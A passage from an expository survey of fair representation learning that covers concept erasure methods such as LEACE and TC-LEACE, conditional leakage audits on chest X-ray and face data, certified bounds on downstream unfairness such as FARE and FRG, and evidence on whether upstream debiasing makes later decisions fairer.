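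The attacker should also receive the task label as an input, because an attribute can be impossible to recover from the representation alone but recoverable once the label is known. In the following example, the erased representation *E′* is *W* xor *S*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. All four combinations of *W* and *S* are equally common among applicants.

| Applicant | *W* | *S* | *E′* |
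|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected man | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hired woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hired man | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half the men and half the women have *E′* = 1, so no attacker can beat chance from *E′* alone. But an attacker that also knows who got the job can work out every applicant's gender, so its conditional AUROC is 1.

### Why overall and within-label erasure conflict

Linear guardedness requires the average representation to be the same for each protected group. An auditor could ask for this across all applicants, as LEACE provides, or separately among the hired and among the rejected. He and colleagues proved that a representation cannot satisfy both requirements if the label and the attribute are associated and a linear model can still use the representation for the task.

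Suppose a linear score averages 1 for hired applicants and 0 for rejected ones, regardless of gender. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women were hired, the score averages 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. Overall guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. Adding 0.2 to every woman's score would make them equal, but hired women would then average 1.2 and hired men 1.0, so the score would reveal gender among the people hired.

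The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a score averages *g*₁ for label 1 and *g*₀ for label 0 in both groups. The groups' overall averages then differ by β(*g*₁ − *g*₀). Overall guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, *g*₁ must equal *g*₀. The average score then no longer distinguishes the labels.

The same conflict appears in the covariance between the representation and the attribute, which LEACE sets to zero:

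Σ_ES = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of applicants hired. For the rejected and the hired respectively, the covariances are c₀ and c₁, the shares of men are ρ₀ and ρ₁, and the average representations are μ₀ and μ₁. The last term is the part of the covariance that comes from differences between the two task labels. If it is not zero after erasure, the first two terms must cancel it, so gender information remains among applicants with at least one of the labels.

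A better overall eraser cannot avoid this. SPLINCE preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, so whenever β is not zero, it must leave some covariance with the attribute among people with the same label. Erasers that aim for complete independence have a more general version of this problem, because if β is not zero, any representation that is independent of gender overall but still informative about hiring must contain some information about gender among people with the same label.

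### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues therefore change what the eraser removes. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) uses the LEACE formula, but its projection covers the two within-label directions, Σ^{+1/2}c₀ and Σ^{+1/2}c₁, instead of the single overall direction. On the fitting data, hired men and hired women then have the same average representation, as do rejected men and rejected women. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE achieves its aim with the smallest mean squared change of any eraser of this form.

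Fitting TC-LEACE requires a sample with both task and attribute labels, but the vendor then applies one fixed transformation to everyone and needs neither label. Eid and colleagues fit a separate projection for each task label and choose between them with a predicted label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) pursued a similar aim during training. It shows that if the representation has the same full distribution in every group within each task label, every classifier built on it has equal true and false positive rates across groups. TC-LEACE matches only the averages, so it does not guarantee this for classifiers with a cut-off.

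TC-LEACE is designed to keep the part of the association between gender and the representation that the task label accounts for. A vendor that uses it can claim that, on the fitting data, linear scores have the same average for men and women with the same label, but not that gender is linearly unpredictable across all applicants.

### Chest X-rays that pass both usual audits

The main test of these ideas used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Pneumothorax appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (about 88%) and in about 11% of those without one, so β was about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886.

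He and colleagues computed the representations with RAD-DINO, a model trained on other chest X-rays. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network as attackers, using the five-round split described earlier, and gave the conditional attackers the diagnosis as well. They set the threshold for leakage at 0.578 by shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis and measuring how high the conditional AUROC rose by chance.

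| Measure (AUROC) | Untreated | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall attack on tube status | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Conditional attack on tube status | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Conditional attack, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear model for pneumothorax | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network for pneumothorax | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE representations would have passed two common audits. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. The overall attack scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886, so comparing it with the diagnosis would have shown no excess leakage. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the representations could still be used to predict who had a tube, with a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797).

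Most of this remaining information is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. Logistic regression alone reached 0.606, partly because the eraser was applied to new patients. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers ruled out this source of error by fitting LEACE on the same images it transformed. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. With TC-LEACE, the figures were 0.502 and 0.483. The two kinds of guardedness therefore do conflict in these data, but the conflict explains only a small part of the 0.771.

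The overall attack also gives a misleading comparison of the two erasers. It scores 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE, although their conditional AUROCs are almost equal. The extra leakage after TC-LEACE is mostly imputation, which TC-LEACE was not designed to remove.

### Where the loss of accuracy falls

LEACE lowered the linear model's AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042, which is 76% less. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. After LEACE, linear models could no longer use much of the task information, though it was still in the representation.

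About 73% of the linear loss after LEACE came from comparing patients with a tube against patients without one. The shift that overall guardedness forces on a score explains this. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and sick and healthy patients differ by an average of Δ standard deviations within each group, LEACE lowers the AUROC for sick patients with a tube against healthy patients without one from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). With β = 0.77, an AUROC of 0.85 falls to about 0.59. The AUROC for sick patients without a tube against healthy patients with one improves, but such pairs are much rarer.

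In the X-ray data, treated pneumothoraces were easier for the linear model to detect than untreated ones before erasure, but harder afterward. A more detailed version of the formula, applied to the original representations, predicted a loss of 0.146 on these comparisons, and the measured loss was 0.128. A vendor can therefore estimate much of the loss for linear models before choosing an eraser.

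Chest tubes are a known shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers, so an eraser could appear more accurate just by leaving the shortcut in place. This does not explain all of TC-LEACE's advantage, because on images without tubes, the linear model's AUROC was 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

### An eraser that increased conditional leakage

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, proposed a simpler method for chest X-rays. It uses linear regression to predict each representation from the patient's age, sex and race, then subtracts the prediction. The method requires these attributes for every new patient. In one data set, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, and they concluded that predicting protected attributes was no longer feasible. They tested this conclusion only with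 linear models and across all patients together.

Subtracting group averages can create conditional leakage where there was none. Suppose a representation is a single number, 1 for hired applicants and 0 for rejected ones, so it reveals nothing about gender beyond what the label reveals. The average is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. After the method subtracts these averages, hired men have 0.6 and hired women 0.8, while rejected men have -0.4 and rejected women -0.2, so the number now reveals gender among applicants with the same label.

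| Applicant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired man | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hired woman | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rejected man | 0 | −0.4 |
| Rejected woman | 0 | −0.2 |

Both groups now average zero, so a fitted linear probe detects no difference between them. But each kind of applicant has a different number, so everyone's gender can be identified from their number.

The same thing happened with the Dunedin X-rays. When He and colleagues applied orthogonalisation to tube status, the neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. These analyses came after the main experiment, but the increases are large and their 95% intervals exclude zero for all three models.

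### Face photographs and a hypothesis that failed

The researchers used CelebA to test how the results depend on β, because one pair of medical attributes cannot show this. CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They explored the data on a fifth of the people and left the rest untouched until the main experiment. Of 100 pairs of attributes chosen beforehand, 85 had enough photographs in every combination. Across these 85 pairs, |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684. The representations came from four general-purpose image models.

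After LEACE, the average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model, and at least 91% of the original conditional leakage remained. As with the X-rays, most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. With CLIP, logistic regression reached only 0.579.

For most of these pairs, the overall and conditional audits gave similar results. Their AUROCs differed by about 0.003 on average and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. If β is close to zero, an auditor can expect imputation to add little to the overall AUROC, but the xor example shows that a conditional test is still necessary.

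The researchers also predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear model's loss on comparisons between groups without noticeably raising conditional leakage. The X-ray results supported this prediction, but the CelebA results did not. On CelebA, conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE and the loss fell on average, but after correction for twelve tests the p-values for the loss were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the 0.05 significance threshold.

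The benefit came almost entirely from strongly associated pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. For the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. The breakdown by strength of association was descriptive, so it suggests when TC-LEACE is worthwhile, but the hypothesis still failed.

### Rare combinations and continuous labels

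The evidence from a realistic release covers one pair of attributes at one hospital. The researchers had already explored these X-rays before fixing their hypotheses, so the X-ray tests provide weaker confirmation than the tests on the sealed photographs.

Only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax. Each round used about 100 of them to estimate one of TC-LEACE's directions in a representation of 768 numbers. This small sample probably explains why logistic regression did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE on new patients. The validation groups contained between one and nine such images, too few to choose the best conditional attacker, so the researchers chose it by overall performance. For BiomedCLIP, this gave a conditional AUROC of 0.648, although the neural network alone reached 0.731, so an auditor with so few cases should report each attacker separately.

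The study covers only binary labels and attributes, and it tests only linear erasers. Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE stopped the neural network from recovering the protected attribute, and the researchers do not offer a nonlinear eraser that works within each label.

When a label has only a few categories, an auditor can in principle test within each one. Continuous labels, such as salary, are harder to handle. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains that each exact value may occur only once, so the auditor must assume that the data are distributed similarly at similar salaries. Without such an assumption, no test can both limit false alarms for every possible distribution and have useful power. Grouping salaries into bands makes the test feasible, but salaries still vary within a band, so the test may count some imputation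 as conditional leakage.

### Who decides what the task permits

A conditional audit treats everything that the task label reveals as permitted, so its result depends on who chose the label and why. In the X-ray example, the hospital authorises recipients to detect pneumothorax, and the audit measures what else they could learn. The association between diagnosis and treatment is a medical fact that the hospital has no reason to hide from someone entitled to the diagnosis.

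In hiring, the label may reflect the employer's discrimination. The more an employer favoured men in the past, the larger β becomes and the more gender information the audit permits. If it hired 60% of men and 10% of women, the ceiling would be 0.75. A vendor could truthfully report no conditional leakage while its representation helped later models reproduce the employer's past decisions. An auditor who doubts the labels should therefore also report overall leakage, or use a task label whose association with gender the employer can justify.

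People whose data a service uses may also disagree with the service about what is permitted. Stadler and colleagues connect their limit on leakage to purpose limitation, the data-protection principle that organisations should use data only for specified purposes. They stress that meeting the limit does not prevent every harmful inference. For example, someone who agrees to an attractiveness rating may not expect to reveal their gender. Stadler and colleagues recommend that providers measure how much the task label reveals about particularly sensitive attributes and tell users the result.

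Imputation also sometimes relies on information that an attacker would not otherwise have. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses the term more broadly, for filling in a missing attribute from a person's other data. The paper compares imputation with attacks on a trained model, where the goal is to identify Hispanic people in the Texas-100X data set. When the attacker had 5,000 similar records, 62% of the 100 most confident imputations were correct, about the same as the 64% for an attack that inspected the model's internals. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24%, but the attack still reached 50% because the model supplied statistical patterns that the attacker did not have. A released representation could likewise reveal how gender and hiring are related to someone who does not already know.

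The vendor and the auditor should therefore record the task label, the reason for permitting it and the value of β before the test. If several teams use the same representation for different tasks, the auditor has to repeat the conditional test for each task, because an inference that one task permits may be new information in another. If a vendor sells representations without specifying a task, the auditor has no label to condition on, and only the overall test can support the vendor's claim to have removed gender.

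## Certificates that bound the unfairness of every later model

A leakage test, overall or conditional, gives only a lower bound on what a later model could recover. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, expresses this in terms of mutual information. If half the people are women, gender carries 1 bit of information per person. If an attacker predicts gender with an average log loss of 0.9 bits, the representation contains at least 0.1 bits about gender. If the loss is 1 bit, the test shows only that the representation contains at least 0 bits, which is true of every representation.

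A certificate is an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every downstream model, even one whose developer wants to discriminate, so it can support a claim about downstream fairness.

### From the best attacker to the most unfair model

In the earlier example, the employer's invitations doubled as guesses at gender. The same is true of any downstream model *g*. If it invites a share r₀ of the women and r₁ of the men, and each invitation counts as "man", its balanced accuracy is

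BA(*g*) = (r₁ + 1 − r₀) / 2, which gives r₁ − r₀ = 2·BA(*g*) − 1.

If the model favours women, reversing the guess gives the same result with r₀ and r₁ swapped. No attacker has a higher balanced accuracy than the best possible one, *h*\*. Therefore

|r₁ − r₀| ≤ 2·BA(*h*\*) − 1.

No smaller limit would hold for every model, because an employer could use *h*\* itself to decide, inviting everyone it labels a man.

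This limit equals the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of those representations, the distance is the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets *A*. The two are equal because |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| is the parity gap of a model that accepts exactly the representations in *A*.

For example, suppose a vendor's representation only records which of three cells an applicant belongs to.

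| Cell | Women (group 0) | Men (group 1) | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | woman |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | either |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | man |

The best attacker guesses "woman" in the second cell and "man" elsewhere, which is right for 80% of the women and 40% of the men. Its balanced accuracy is 0.6, so no downstream model can have a gap above 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. An employer that accepts only the third cell reaches this limit, because it accepts 40% of the men and 20% of the women. An auditor can check all eight ways to accept or reject the three cells. Four have a gap of 0.2 and four have no gap. A model that decides partly at random averages over these eight rules, so its gap cannot exceed 0.2 either.

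### How FARE computes a certificate

The example assumes that the vendor knows the exact share of each group in each cell. In practice the vendor has only a sample, and with an ordinary neural network encoder it cannot work out the best attacker at all. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) solved this by allowing the encoder only a limited number of outputs.

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into cells by a series of conditions on their data. Everyone in the same cell gets the same representation. In one tree for US income data, a cell held all graduates aged 25 or over who worked in managerial, business or scientific jobs. Because people with different data share a cell, the encoder is not one-to-one, and the theorem about one-to-one networks does not apply to it.

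To choose each condition, the tree minimises

(1 − γ)·Gini(task label) + γ·(0.5 − Gini(attribute)).

Gini is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people in a cell who have one of the two values. It is 0 if everyone has the same value and 0.5 if the cell is evenly split. The first term favours cells in which people have the same task label, and the second favours cells that mix men and women. A larger γ puts more weight on fairness.

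With a finite number of cells, the balanced accuracy of the best attacker is a sum:

BA(*h*\*) = Σᵢ pᵢ · max( qᵢ(0) / 2q(0), qᵢ(1) / 2q(1) ).

Here pᵢ is the share of all people who are in cell *i*, qᵢ(0) and qᵢ(1) are the shares of women and men within that cell, and q(0) and q(1) are their shares overall. If the three-cell example has equal numbers of men and women, the sum is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.6, as before.

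Jovanović and colleagues replace each unknown quantity with a cautious estimate from a different part of the data. They use the training data to find lower limits for the overall shares of men and women, with a 0.5% chance of error. They then use data from people kept out of the tree's training to find an upper limit for each cell's term with the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. The chance that any of these upper limits is wrong is at most 4%. Finally, they average the upper limits over a test sample and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one, with another 0.5% chance of error. If the result is *S*, the certificate is 2*S* − 1, with at least 95% confidence.

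The table applies this procedure to the three-cell example, assuming that each of the three samples happens to match the true shares exactly.

| People in each sample | Certificate | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With more cells, each cell contains fewer people and its interval must meet a stricter confidence level, so the certificate becomes looser.

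### Five requirements for a practical certificate

Earlier research had proved many upper bounds on unfairness, but Jovanović and colleagues argue that none gave a vendor a number it could rely on. They list five requirements for such a number.

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The bound holds with high probability for the vendor's own sample | Bounds that hold only on average over many possible samples |
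| It holds for a sample of limited size | Bounds that replace the best attacker with a trained network and ignore the error |
| It makes no assumptions about how the data are distributed | Bounds that apply only to, for example, mixtures of normal distributions |
| It makes no assumptions about the downstream model | Bounds that cover only one family of models |
| It gives a value below 1 on real data | Bounds that nobody can compute or that allow any gap |

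FARE meets all five. Its certificate also covers models that sort people into more than two classes, because the largest gap always comes from a model that uses only two. But the limit for log-linear models failed with four classes.

### What FARE's certificates cost

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on income records from California (about 184,000 people) and the whole United States (1.6 million), with sex as the protected attribute. They also tested it on health insurance records (218,000 people), with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute. They varied the maximum number of cells under settings that favoured either fairness or accuracy. The most accurate FARE models were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the original data, but the most accurate representations did not have the lowest certified bounds on unfairness.

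| Setting | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the accuracy setting, more cells reduced the measured gap but more than doubled the certificate. Extra cells give more information to a user who wants to discriminate. The estimates were also less certain, because this setting allowed cells as small as ten people and kept only a tenth of the training data for estimation.

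On the health records, one representation had a certificate of 0.391, and a small neural network trained on it had a gap of 0.262. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more models on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below 0.391. Some of the models trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the first network, so an auditor who measured only that network would have underestimated how unfair a model could be even when trained only for accuracy.

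A certificate also covers tasks that the vendor never considered. On five new medical prediction tasks, the certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.73. A certificate of 0.73 meets the fifth requirement, but a model could still accept 80% of one group and 7% of the other. In predicting one group of conditions, FARE reached 74.4% accuracy with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and a certificate of 0.55. The best competing method, which has no certificate, reached 78.3% under the same limit on the measured gap.

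The procedure can also certify a limit on the equalized odds gap if the vendor applies it separately to people with each task label. But tight limits on both gaps restrict how useful any downstream model can be. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that for a yes-or-no decision,

TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ) / |β|

within each group. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, ε is the parity gap, ρ is the larger of the differences between the groups' true positive rates and between their false positive rates, and β is the difference in base rates, which was 0.2 in the earlier hiring example. With both gaps limited to 0.05, TPR − FPR cannot exceed 0.5 there. A model might then invite 75% of the applicants the employer would have hired, but also 25% of those it would have rejected. If both gaps are zero, the model cannot predict hiring at all. When Matsui Smola and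 Smola tested three kinds of debiasing encoder on three data sets, most lost considerably more predictive information than this limit requires.

### FRG and the option to return no solution

FARE trains an encoder and then computes a certificate, so the vendor has to accept the resulting bound or try other settings. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, which reverses this order. The vendor first chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable chance of error, δ. FRG then returns a representation that meets these limits or reports "No Solution Found".

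FRG first sets aside part of the data for a final test. It then trains a candidate encoder on the rest to keep as much information as possible while an estimated upper bound on the gap stays below ε. In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues doubled this estimate because repeated use of the same data makes a candidate look fairer than it is.

The next step, adversarial inference, trains an attacker on the candidate's representations. Luo and colleagues show that a model's parity gap equals the absolute covariance between its decisions and the attribute, divided by the attribute's variance. An attacker that maximises this covariance is therefore the most unfair downstream model.

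In the fairness test, FRG applies the attacker to the people it set aside. It pairs men with women, records the difference between the attacker's outputs for each pair, and computes a confidence interval for the average difference with Student's *t*-test. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the attacker labels 52% of the men and 48% of the women as men. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.077. The candidate passes if ε is 0.08, but not if it is 0.04. FRG does not test a second candidate after a failure, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

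Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult (41,000 people), health records (55,000) and Californian income records (195,000). The protected attribute was gender in the first two datasets and marital status, with five categories, in the third. They trained each method 20 times for each value of ε, with δ = 0.1. FRG returned a solution at least 90% of the time and exceeded the limit at most 10% of the time. Most of the six competing methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when ε was small. FARE also kept the gap within the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε, and its downstream models tended to be less accurate.

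These trials give limited evidence about the failure rate. At 95% confidence, even a method with no violations in 20 trials could have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

Strict limits can also leave little useful information in the representation. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, FRG found no solution when Luo and colleagues multiplied the estimated bound by 1.5 or less. When they doubled it, FRG always found one, but the downstream AUROC was only 0.59. With a factor of 2.25 or more, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

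### When the attacker is not the best one

FRG's proof assumes that the fairness test uses the best possible attacker. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate this attacker with a separately trained model. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the trained attacker's score, but not for how much better another attacker could do. If the trained attacker has a gap of 0.03 and the best possible attacker has a gap of 0.15, FRG can pass the representation at ε = 0.08 even though every statistical step is correct.

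A weak attacker makes the test easier to pass. On Adult, where two thirds of the people are men, such an attacker might label everyone a man. The difference would then be zero for every pair and the confidence interval would have no width, so the representation would pass at any ε. In the earlier example with the numbers *a* and *b*, a fitted logistic regression also gives everyone the same score, although a model that multiplies the two numbers can invite every woman and no man.

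FARE does not depend on a trained attacker, because it accounts for the best guess in every cell. Its certificates are looser than FRG's partly because they rule out more, so the two sets of certificates are not directly comparable. An auditor should treat FRG's guarantee as conditional and test it with attackers from other families, as in any leakage test.

Luo and colleagues also tried to avoid the assumption by using a proved link between mutual information and the parity gap, but the link is too loose to be practical. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2 on Adult, they had to keep an upper bound on mutual information below 0.0044. The measured gaps were then close to zero, and downstream accuracy was poor. In one published example, representations with a mutual information of about 0.035 had a measured gap of 0.15, but the formula guarantees that gap only when mutual information is 0.0025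 or less.

### What can invalidate a certificate

Both methods assume that future applicants come from the same population as the sample. Suppose a recruitment campaign changes the men's shares in the three-cell example from 30%, 30% and 40% to 20%, 30% and 50%. Accepting only the third cell now gives a gap of 0.3, which is above both the original true limit of 0.2 and the certificate of 0.28 from samples of 10,000. The largest gap can grow by up to the sum of the total variation distances that the two groups' distributions move. If a vendor can limit that change to 0.05 per group, it can add 0.10 to its certificate to account for it.

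When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results were somewhat worse. If the task changes but the applicants stay the same, as when the employer starts to look for different skills, both guarantees still hold because they cover every possible decision rule.

A certificate also covers only models that use the certified representation alone. In the example with *a* and *b*, each number by itself has the same distribution for women and men, so a vendor that released only one could truthfully certify a gap of zero. If one vendor released *a* and another released *b*, an employer that combined them could identify everyone's gender.

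Choosing among encoders can also invalidate the stated confidence. A FARE certificate has at most a 5% chance of error if the vendor fixed the encoder before looking at the estimation data. If the vendor instead computes certificates for 100 encoders on the same data and releases the encoder with the lowest bound, that bound is more likely than the others to be too low by chance. The vendor can avoid this by certifying the chosen encoder on new data. An outside auditor also needs evidence that the vendor followed the procedure, which cryptographic proofs could in principle provide.

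### Certificates for continuous representations

Language models and other large general-purpose models usually produce hundreds or thousands of continuous numbers rather than a few cells. With *k* cells, comparing the groups' shares in *k* − 1 of them is enough to bound the unfairness of every possible decision rule. Matsui Smola and Smola showed that no finite list of comparisons does this for continuous data in general, because two groups' distributions can match on every comparison in the list and still differ on another.

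A larger sample does not solve the problem. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for continuous data, any upper confidence bound on total variation that makes no assumptions about the distributions must equal 1 with probability at least its confidence level, so a 95% bound equals 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds however large the sample is, even if the groups are identical and the representation is a single number. No two people in a continuous sample have exactly the same value, so the data cannot rule out that men's and women's possible values are finely interleaved but never overlap, in which case a sufficiently detailed model could tell the groups apart. Lower bounds are much easier to obtain, because one decision rule that accepts the two groups at different rates is enough.

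Computers store numbers with limited precision, so real representations have a finite number of possible values, but far too many to compare groups reliably. Rounding 20 numbers to one bit each still leaves about a million possible values. With that many, distinguishing identical groups from clearly different ones takes on the order of 10,000 people per group, according to the rates that Hore and Barber cite, and estimating the distance between the groups takes well over 75,000. With 512 numbers, neither is possible without further assumptions.

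A vendor can still assign each continuous representation to one of a few cells and release only the cell. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on the Californian income data with *k*-means, which groups similar records without regard to gender. Their procedure produced valid certificates for up to 500 cells, but the certificates and the measured gaps were much worse than with FARE's trees.

Hore and Barber propose adding noise instead. Their blurred total variation is the distance between the groups after every representation has received random noise of a chosen size *h*. With *n* people in one group and *m* in the other, a valid upper bound at confidence 1 − α is

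blurred distance between the two samples + √[ (ln(1/α) / 2) · (1/*n* + 1/*m*) ].

With 10,000 people per group and 95% confidence, the second term is only about 0.017. Hore and Barber do not discuss fairness, but the inequality between attackers and decisions also applies here. If a vendor adds the noise before release, the bound limits the parity gap of every model trained on the noisy representations. The vendor must add the noise only once per person, because a user with many noisy copies could average out the noise.

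The first term is the difficulty, because in many dimensions people's representations are so far apart that a little noise does not make the samples overlap. The blurred distance then stays close to 1 even for identical groups. Hore and Barber proved that no other method can avoid this when the data are spread out in all directions. A lot of noise makes the bound small but also removes the useful information. If every representation has length at most 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 8 to each of its numbers guarantees a gap below 0.1 without any data. But by the same calculation, no model using the noisy representations could accept suitable applicants more than 10 percentage points more often than unsuitable ones.

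There is a useful range in between if the representations lie close to a space with few dimensions, because the difficulty depends on that smaller number. The bound is valid even if they don't, so a vendor can compute it without knowing whether they do.

Other recent guarantees cover fewer downstream models. FairSplit trains an encoder whose output it divides into numbers that the classifier may use and numbers that collect protected information. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, proved that

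difference in average scores ≤ *c* · *B* · √(*K* · *d*) · √HSIC.

*K* is the number of classes, *d* is the number of values the classifier may use, *B* is its largest weight, and *c* depends on the sizes of the groups. The HSIC in this formula uses linear similarity. FairSplit's bound does not support a claim about every downstream model. The proof covers only linear classifiers, and the bound grows if a later user chooses larger weights. The bound also limits average scores, not acceptance rates. For the numbers *a* and *b*, this HSIC is zero and so is the bound, yet an employer that invites everyone with *a* + *b* above 1 has a parity gap of 0.5.

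The nonlinear erasers of Simai and colleagues and Akbari and colleagues do not come with such a certificate either.

An employer that only needs assurance about its own model has more options. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) presents a training method that returns a classifier with high-probability bounds on its error and unfairness on new data. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) develops audits for a classifier whose future data may differ from the sample. It measures the difference by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far values have moved. Neither guarantee covers another model later trained on the same representation.

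## Whether removal from the representation makes decisions fairer

A certificate uses a limit on leakage to guarantee a limit on unfair decisions, but vendors of large models can rarely compute one. Without one, an auditor who finds little leakage still has to check how the finished system treats people.

Even complete removal guarantees only one kind of fairness. If a representation is independent of gender, any model that uses only that representation invites the same share of men and women. Suppose the employer's records class 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women as suitable, and the model invites 30 of each. If it ranks applicants perfectly within each group, it invites 75% of the suitable men and all of the suitable women, along with 10 unsuitable women. This may be a reasonable correction if past discrimination shaped the records, but if the records are accurate, the model treats equally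 suitable people differently.

Fair decisions are not evidence of removal either, as the results of Cerrato and colleagues on COMPAS showed.

### Word associations and errors in later tasks

The first large studies of this question date from 2020 to 2022 and used models much smaller than today's. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether less bias in word embeddings meant less bias in the systems built on them. They measured bias inside the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word *w*, WEAT computes

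*s*(*w*) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words.

If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words, its *s* is 0.10. WEAT then compares *s* for one set of words, such as those about careers, with *s* for another, such as those about family.

They measured bias in outcomes as the gap between groups in precision (the share of a system's positive predictions that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds). The tasks were coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and detecting hate speech in English and in Spanish tweets. To get a range of bias levels, they made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, by dropping sentences from the training text or by moving the word vectors after training.

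Across hundreds of models, no relationship between WEAT and outcome gaps held for all tasks, languages and embedding methods. In coreference resolution, the two had a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers had adjusted the vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text.

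Part of the mismatch came from the choice of WEAT words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the outcome tests. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference resolution but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on coreference resolution.

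WEAT measures average associations, not leakage, so an attacker may still recover gender from embeddings even when career words are no closer to male words than family words are. These results are therefore evidence against using WEAT to predict outcomes, but they do not show whether leakage tests would predict them better.

### Debiasing before and after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a language model, training it further on data for a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning made its later predictions fairer. They used SentDebias, which estimates a set of bias directions and subtracts them from the word embeddings. They then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns.

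SentDebias weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations, but the predictions hardly changed. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to classify surgeons correctly if their biographies had originally used "he" rather than "she". Across occupations, the disparities without debiasing had a correlation of 0.96 with those at 50 times the standard debiasing strength. The disparities also stayed about the same size, which the correlation alone does not show, because it would equal 1 even if every disparity had halved.

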